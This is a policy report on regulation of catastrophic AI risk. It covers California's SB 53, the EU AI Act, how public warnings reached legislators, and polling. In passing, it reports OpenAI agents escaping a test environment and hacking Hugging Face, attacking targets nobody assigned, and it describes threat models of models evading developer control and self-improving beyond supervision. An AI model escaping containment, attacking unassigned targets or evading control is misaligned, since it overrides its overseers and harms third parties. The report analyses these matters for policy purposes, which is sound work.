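# How regulation of catastrophic AI risk shapes what developers do: from public debate to law to conduct

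## What this kind of regulation is and what it is meant to change

Regulation of catastrophic AI risk consists of laws, codes and standards that require companies building the most capable AI models to look for and guard against ways those models could cause mass harm. This small, recent part of AI law covers the models themselves and their makers, whereas most AI rules cover particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The main examples are a few articles of the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

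None of these laws requires developers to get official approval before selling a model, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but legislators chose weaker requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington research institute CSIS, lists four duties common to all nine: to write a plan for managing severe risks, to publish it (often with redactions), to assess what dangerous things a model can do, and to take measures against the dangers found.

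Under SB 53, each company decides what goes into its plan, and the law then holds the company to it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project, said that developers' only obligation is to follow the rules they choose (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). According to Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, the law is also meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy and to let government bodies check what companies claim.

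### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002 and restated it in *Existential Risk*. His definition includes a world where people survive but can never recover what they lost. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked, noted that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everyone understands it. One example is an AI system that permanently escapes human control and acts in ways that people cannot survive.

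A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass harm short of extinction. US state laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* gives the examples of someone using a model to design a new biological weapon or to organise a large attack on power grids.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. California needs a test that a court can apply, so its law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. EU law instead refers to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and to the "systemic risk" that comes from the most capable of them.

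A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Its core is usually a set of if-then commitments: if a test shows that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will take a certain precaution. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, summarises the second version of one such framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "high" level in one of these areas needs safeguards and security controls. At the "critical" level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

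In a transparency report, published with a new model, the developer states which risks it assessed and what it found. Companies often include the report in a "system card", a longer description of how they trained and tested the model. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI published evaluations in which it rated the model "critical" for cyberattacks.

### From warning to conduct

For a warning about AI to change what a company does, it has to pass through several hands. The chain has five links.

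| Link | What happens | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings | Scientists, executives and campaigners warn that AI could cause mass harm. | Legislators do not believe them, or have more pressing worries. |
| Legislative attention | Legislators hold hearings and draft bills. | The bills fail, or a governor vetoes them. |
| Legal text | A bill becomes law and sets particular duties. | Amendments remove the duties that would have mattered most. |
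| Incentives | Fines, publicity and customers give companies a reason to comply. | The fines are too small, or nobody checks. |
| Conduct | The developer acts differently. | The developer changes its paperwork and little else. |

Most of these breaks have already occurred somewhere. In 2023 AI safety was a leading concern for many governments, but political interest then shifted away from it. CSIS points to the changing names of the international summits. The AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. Over the same period, the US federal government stopped promoting safety rules and began opposing the states that wrote them.

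Britain, which hosted the 2023 summit, shows that attention can last for years without producing a law. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed what the country still lacked, including a legal power to get access to models, a duty to supply safety evidence before release, and mandatory incident reporting. California's legislators passed a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

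SB 53, the milder successor, became law a year later. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it. Among the provisions it lost was a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, which legislators added in July 2025 and removed before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one.

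The formal incentives are modest. A violation of SB 53 can cost a company up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the heaviest duties cover and far less for the leading developers. A fine of that size would not by itself make it worthwhile to delay a major model. If the law does influence developers, much of that influence must come from other pressures, such as bad publicity or the worry that a stricter law will follow.

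Developers may produce the documents a law requires without changing what they do. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly risk summaries large developers must file could become a formality from which regulators learn nothing. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires, and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without assigning any tiers. OpenAI told Forlini that it is confident it complies with the law. If the allegation is correct, SB 53 led OpenAI to publish a commitment but not to follow it.

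### Four kinds of conduct

"Changing what developers do" can mean several things, and a law may succeed at one and fail at the rest. A rule can change:

- what a developer publishes, such as safety frameworks, transparency reports and accounts of incidents;
- what it tests, for example whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and whether outsiders get to run the test;
- what it builds, which includes the safeguards around a model and the security that keeps thieves from copying it, as well as the model itself;
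- what it releases or withholds, and to whom.

SB 53 directly regulates what companies publish. It affects testing, safeguards and release mostly by requiring each company to follow its own framework, so its effect on them depends on how much the company promised. In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta committed not to release a model at its "high" risk level and to stop development at "critical". Other frameworks leave more room for judgement.

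Outsiders can also see some kinds of conduct more easily than others. Anyone can count published documents, but outsiders know only as much about tests as the developer describes, and they know even less about safeguards. The public may never learn that a company has withheld a model unless the company announces it, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it restricted the release of its Mythos model. The evidence is therefore likely to be best for publication, the conduct furthest removed from actual harm. A finding that companies have published more since the laws took effect would be useful, but it would not establish that their models are safer.

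### Telling the law's effect from other causes

When a developer does something new after a law takes effect, the law may be the reason, but the developer may also be keeping an earlier voluntary promise, trying to win business customers who want reassurance, or reacting to an alarming incident. Attributing the change to the law means claiming that the developer would have acted differently without it, which nobody can observe directly.

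It is especially hard to tell what these laws changed, because they copied what leading companies already did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers pledged to publish safety frameworks. In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, 12 companies published or updated one. California's legislators wrote in the act that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, reproduces this finding. If they were right, any effect of the law should appear among the developers that lagged behind, and in how regular and complete the reports are. The mere existence of a framework at OpenAI or Anthropic is not evidence that the law had an effect.

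Companies also influenced the law. CSIS describes a "complex coevolution" between governments and companies, in which the stricter bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice passed. A company may make a voluntary promise in the hope of heading off a statute, so a promise that predates a law can still be partly a response to the threat of it.

Two episodes show how easily one could wrongly credit SB 53 with a change in what developers do. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They did so under their own frameworks, before SB 53 took effect. Had they done so a year later, many people would have credited the California law. In the second episode, Anthropic reported that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered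 a government review of models before release and settled in June 2026 on a voluntary scheme. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements to let a federal testing centre examine their models before release. SB 53 was in force by then, but it requires no such agreement, and the capabilities of Mythos are a much more likely explanation for the government's renewed interest.

In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that it was "too early to assess in detail" how the new legal requirements would affect companies' risk management or the risks themselves. That was fair at the time, because they drew on evidence published before December 2025, when SB 53 was not yet in force. Evidence has appeared since, and how useful it is for establishing causes depends on the type of evidence.

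The simplest test of whether the law matters is whether conduct changes around the date when it begins to bind. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) applied this test to safety frameworks by comparing successive versions and measuring the share of substantive changes that the developer's own account of the revision did not clearly announce. That share was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before 1 January 2026 and 67 percent for the five completed after it, although SB 53 now requires a published justification for material changes. Eight revisions are too few for a causal claim, and Zhu makes none. Language models also did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Still, the figures show no sign of improvement.

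Another weakness of relying on timing is that a law has several dates. Newsom signed SB 53 three months before it took effect. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. A company might act on any of these dates, or earlier if it expects the law. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, chose the date the fines began and gave developers one more month to react. They searched more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, along with discussions and records of edits. Only about 1,500 items mentioned the AI Act, and those that dealt with compliance mostly stated who was responsible for it, not how anyone had achieved it. Developers can comply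 without naming the Act. Most people who post on Hugging Face also do not build frontier models, so the study is better evidence about the wider community than about the few companies that do.

A comparison with firms that the law does not cover would be stronger, because an incident or a change in the market should affect covered and uncovered firms alike. For example, one could compare developers above and below California's $500 million revenue threshold. But the sample would be small, since Zhu found only twelve developers that had published a framework after the Seoul summit, and only seven with two or more labelled versions to compare. Large companies also differ from small ones in many ways besides their legal duties, and a small company may copy a practice that the law requires of a large one, which would hide the law's effect.

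Companies' stated reasons can help where numbers are scarce. OpenAI told Forlini that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks, and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. If this is true, the company wrote a new document because of the law and kept doing its safety work under the old one. But OpenAI was answering an accusation, and companies in general have reason to present whatever they do as lawful or public-spirited.

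Documents are harder to adjust after the fact, especially when their wording can be matched to a statute. The first version of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. The framework commits the company to publishing a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. Zhu found that this commitment follows SB 53 almost word for word, which is hard to explain unless the law prompted it. The same comparison showed that when Anthropic revised its older, voluntary framework in 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into a compliance document, and its account of the revision did not connect the two documents. Someone who read only the compliance document could mistake an old voluntary commitment for an effect of regulation.

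## How warnings about catastrophe reach legislators

Legislators hear far more warnings than they can act on. The political scientist John Kingdon studied which ones get their attention in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he interviewed about 250 people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US federal government. He concluded that an issue moves up the agenda when three things meet, each of which develops mostly on its own:

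- a recognised problem. Officials come to see some condition as one that the government should do something about. Statistics can persuade them, and so can a "focusing event" such as a plane crash, although Kingdon found that an event usually strengthens a worry people already have.
- a ready proposal. Specialists in universities, think tanks, agencies and legislative offices draft and revise ideas, often for years before anyone in power wants one. The ideas that last are those that look workable.
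- political will. Elections, the national mood and organised interests determine whether politicians want to act.

Kingdon called the moment when all three meet a policy window. Someone usually has to connect them, typically a legislator or advocate who presents a proposal they already had ready as the answer to the problem in the news. Windows close quickly because news coverage shifts, the people in power change, or officials feel they have done enough. An open window gets a proposal serious consideration, but the proposal is still far from becoming law.

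Warnings about AI catastrophe mostly affect the first condition. They can convince a legislator that a problem exists, but someone still has to write a workable bill and find the votes for it.

### The 2023 wave, led by argument

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people, including legislators, talked to a capable language model for the first time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter in which it asked AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and chief executives signed it.

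Both texts relied on reasoning about what future models might do and on the standing of the people who signed them. Neither cited a disaster that had already happened.

Political leaders took up the question of existential risk from AI within months. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how society should assess risks of disaster, lists the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament among the places where it came up. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read the extinction statement aloud to the Parliament in her State of the Union address. In November, Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

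Legislators sometimes understood a warning about catastrophe differently from how it was meant. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest long-term fear.

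The wave of warnings produced few legal duties at the time. EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act at the end of 2023, but the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), the Brussels think tank CEPS noted with relief that the Act does not mention human extinction. In the US Senate, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI safety bill in November 2023, but it did not become law.

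In Kingdon's terms, many officials had accepted that there was a problem, but the best-known proposal was not ready for use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. A pause would also have held back Amodei's own company. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly, but it did not explain how they would enforce one.

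Interest then faded. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on in January 2026, Amodei dated the peak of "doomerism" to 2023 and 2024. He thought the later talk of opportunity ignored real threats and that the danger had come closer. Yet California and New York passed their frontier-model laws in 2025, between the two waves. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener already had a vetoed bill to rework. A warning can therefore influence law after the public has stopped discussing it, if someone in a legislature keeps working on a proposal.

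### The 2026 wave, led by incidents and insiders

The second wave included warnings from AI company employees and drew on actual incidents. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The same month, news broke that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

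On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in a thread on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (NDTV, *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*). The thread received tens of millions of views (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI act as people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger estimated the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent (AFP, *AI could kill us by decade-end*, 2026).

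Both men said they feared future systems. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and Hubinger called the risk from them low. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI faster than people can supervise the process.

Four days later Amodei published his essay. He gave two reasons for slowing down: since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face intrusion had shown a group of agents attacking targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

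1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's main competitors agreed with him in public. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI and that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path and linked it to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body.

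President Trump replied on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes how Trump grouped the idea with climate change and the Russia investigation. Trump also argued that a slowdown would waste the US lead over China, and that industry leaders do not normally ask for rules that would bankrupt them. (A later section covers whether AI companies use fear to gain an advantage.) Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has also called the risks overblown (Business Standard, *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*).

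Members of Congress cited different evidence depending on what they wanted to pass. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, who proposed federal guidance on tracking and controlling AI agents, pointed to the Hugging Face intrusion (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Ted Lieu, co-author of a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, called Coxon's thread "exhibit number 739" for passing it (NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?*). Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), said in a Senate speech that many of the most knowledgeable people in the world believe AI cannot be controlled.

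Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three state laws, called the intrusion a "warning shot". But they asked the companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

The House had one week of work left before its election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The White House and the companies signed a voluntary accord in September. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that by early December there was still no consensus on what a federal law should contain, and that Trump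 remained opposed to anything that might slow the industry.

### What the public is worried about

Legislators also pay attention to voters' opinions, and polls from autumn 2026 seem to show great alarm. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very (38 percent) or somewhat (35 percent) concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

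That level of concern is not entirely new. In an August 2023 poll of registered voters, 76 percent thought that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. People can also be concerned about a threat without expecting it. In a Politico poll taken in mid-September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, 17 percent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

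Views on the pace of AI hardly moved over the year either. In February, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71 percent said "too fast". After the summer's incidents and the September warnings, the figure was 64 percent in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov's title for its late-September results, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), is some evidence to the contrary.

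Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart. At the start of June, YouGov found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the September AP-NORC poll, the figures were about three-quarters and about half. This would be consistent with Republican voters following Trump, but the two pollsters asked different questions, so comparing their results cannot establish that he influenced voters or even that opinion changed.

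Wording has a large effect on answers about what to do, as three surveys on stopping AI development show.

| Survey | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options on the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

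The highest figure comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause. When people can choose a slowdown instead, most of those who want restraint choose it, so a legislator who quotes that figure to support a moratorium is probably overstating what voters want. Answers about general attitudes to AI depend less on wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle option such as "equally concerned and excited" when it is offered, but that more Americans were negative about AI than positive in every survey.

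Catastrophe is only one of several reasons people are negative about AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Jobs matter at least as much. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

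Data centres are a separate and mostly local grievance. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 65 percent of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their community in March 2026, chiefly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In August, survey researchers found the same level of opposition and asked people to explain it in their own words. They report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its makers in general.

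Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that midterm voters appear to have given legislators a mandate on AI policy, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half said that "AI and data centers" weighed heavily on their vote. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the NBC question as being about data centres alone, which 23 percent called crucial to their vote and 33 percent a major factor. If that description is right, the poll measured anger about data centres more than fear of extinction. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy also ranked higher.

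People who expect AI to do more harm than good also tend to oppose data centres, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Some politicians have linked the two issues. William Lawrence, a newly elected member of Congress from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Opposition to data centres may therefore win safety bills some votes that fear of catastrophe alone could not.

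### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics said the 2023 warnings drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. The journal *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial, and a House of Lords committee later agreed in part. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee said fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

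CEPS criticised longtermism, the view that influencing the far future should be the top priority, mainly for how it weighs future harms. Policymakers normally compare a measure with doing nothing, and they discount distant harms partly because those harms may never happen. CEPS argued that longtermists refuse to discount at all, so one speculative disaster outweighs everything else, including pandemics and climate change, which AI might help to prevent. It mentioned distraction from current harms only in passing.

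This criticism is weaker against the warnings of 2026. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Amodei of 6 to 12 months, and ordinary discounting makes little difference over such periods. The likelihood of the harm is still disputed. CEPS also judged that the alarm had not swayed EU regulators, which counts against the idea that the alarm pushed present harms off their agenda.

The best test of the distraction claim concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants were assigned to read five news headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read none. ChatGPT rewrote real news items in the style of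 the *New York Times* so that only the content differed. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later studies, how likely and how serious those harms were.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised the immediate-harm rating by 0.18 points. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

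One result did suggest that existential warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, this difference was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the difference was small, positive and not significant, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

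The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or job losses, but they do not show whether the same holds for legislatures. A survey respondent can worry more about everything at once, but a committee that spends a day on superintelligence cannot spend that day on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, also says that the experiments do not settle the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

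Testing this would require counting the hearings, questions and debates that a legislature devoted to each kind of harm before and after a wave of warnings. The list of plans for the new US Congress is weaker evidence. Crowell & Moring found proposals on data centres, workers and civil rights alongside those on frontier models, so the September warnings had not pushed the other subjects off the list. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and any crowding out would appear later, when leaders decide which bills get a vote.

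### How far the warnings moved lawmakers

The effect of the 2023 warnings on public opinion is very hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT's arrival. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed near that level, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Pew ran the 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so both the spread of ChatGPT and the warning letters came between the two surveys.

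ChatGPT seems to have done more than the warnings to get politicians' attention. Bostrom had written about existential risk since 2002 without prompting any summit of governments, but in 2023 politicians had a product they could try for themselves. The warnings did influence what leaders said once they were paying attention. Von der Leyen repeated the statement's words, and the British government held a summit on frontier AI safety when it could have chosen schools or copyright. The warnings' effect on legislation that year is much harder to find.

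All five federal proposals that WLRN describes were public before Amodei published his essay, so the essay cannot have prompted any of them. The FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of large developers, and Lieu's shutdown bill both reached the House on 23 July 2026, almost seven weeks before Coxon resigned. Sanders announced his ban on 3 September, and Thune and Klobuchar were reworking their bill from 2023. The essay gave the sponsors publicity and an unusual ally. Lieu's joke about exhibit number 739 also suggests that he had been collecting arguments for a bill he already had.

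There is stronger evidence that the Hugging Face intrusion moved lawmakers, because Gottheimer, Lawler and the three state legislators named it as a reason for acting. But Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Legislators could see the intrusion as a warning only if they already had some idea of what a more capable system might do in the same position, and they got that idea largely from the earlier debate. This fits Kingdon's observation that events reinforce existing worries.

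The September warnings are less likely to have reached legislators through public opinion, since the polls barely moved between spring and autumn. People who lobby Congress do cite public engagement, but as a longer trend. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and states had begun passing laws.

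The clearest trace of the debate in a legal text is in a draft of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting in November. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the new version adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. This was the danger that the company employees had described in July and that Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei stressed in September. The Hugging Face intrusion does not explain the addition, because it was a case of hacking. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

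## How a feared catastrophe is written into a legal definition

The people who warned about AI in 2023 and 2026 feared an event that has never happened, and they disagreed widely about how likely it was. A statute has to be more specific than that fear, because a company must know in advance whether a duty applies to it, and a court must be able to decide afterwards whether the company met it. Drafters in Brussels and Sacramento therefore defined what kind of harm counts, what causes it, and which models the rules cover.

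The word "extinction" does not appear in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and CEPS noted that the AI Act does not mention human extinction either. Both regimes cover the loss of human control over AI, the expected cause of catastrophe in most of the 2026 warnings, but they list it alongside other dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks.

| | EU: systemic risk | California: catastrophic risk |
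|---|---|---|
| Harm | Negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Cause | The capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models | One of three named kinds of model behaviour |
| Likelihood | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" | "Foreseeable and material" |
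| Exclusions in the definition | None | Three, including information that is already public |

### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU defines systemic risk in point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of their foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

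Taken literally, the Act's definition counts even mass death as a systemic risk because of its effect on the market. The wording is odd, probably because the EU used its power over the single market to pass the Act. The European Commission's summary is plainer and calls systemic risks "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives examples of these risks. Recitals are explanatory passages that help courts interpret a law but create no duties. The examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes, help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The largest is a chain reaction that affects "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", though the list is open-ended and does not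 exclude anything worse.

The voluntary Code of Practice is more specific. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they start from a list of broader types of risk, including those to fundamental rights and societal well-being. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named the same four risks and added threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

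The EU definition includes negative effects on "society as a whole", so it can cover existential risk without naming it. Human extinction would plainly be such an effect, and so would a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, which Bostrom also counts as an existential catastrophe. But the definition also covers much smaller harms, and it gives no guidance on how much more precaution the larger ones deserve. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which suggests that a company should guard against a very severe harm even if it is unlikely, but it does not specify how to combine the two factors.

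### Catastrophic risk in California

Where the EU has a list of values, SB 53 has its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk must be that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above that threshold in a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

1. give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
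2. carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires the harm and the behaviour together. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mistakenly lists them as alternatives, which would make the law much broader. Under the enacted text, a model that escapes its developer's control but could not plausibly cause harm on that scale poses no catastrophic risk.

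If a human hacker directs a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the model has human supervision, so the attack arguably does not count as the second behaviour, even if it does several billion dollars of damage. On this reading, the power-grid attack that Brookings gave as an example would qualify only if the model acted largely by itself. The EU's Code covers offensive hacking without this condition.

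The act also excludes some harms. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The act also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

The definition covers extinction, because an AI that escaped control and killed everyone would exceed the threshold of 50 deaths. The act requires only a foreseeable risk, so a company must plan for it even if no one has died. However, the act treats a risk to 60 people the same as a risk to everyone. Developers may set several tiers of danger in their own frameworks, but the act does not require them to.

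The words "single incident" exclude gradual harm from the definition, such as a society handing over one decision after another to AI until it cannot take them back. The definition also excludes mass manipulation of voters unless it comes with one of the three behaviours and the required deaths or damage. Both of these feared catastrophes could fall within the EU definition.

In return for these omissions, California has a definition whose central test is numerical. A legislator could vote for the bill without believing that superintelligence is possible, and a judge does not have to decide whether it is. Many precautions are also the same for smaller and larger catastrophes. For example, a safeguard that stops a model from helping to build a weapon works whether the weapon would kill a hundred people or a million. But courts would still have to decide what "material", "serious injury" and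 "loss of control" mean, because the act does not define them.

### Which developers are covered

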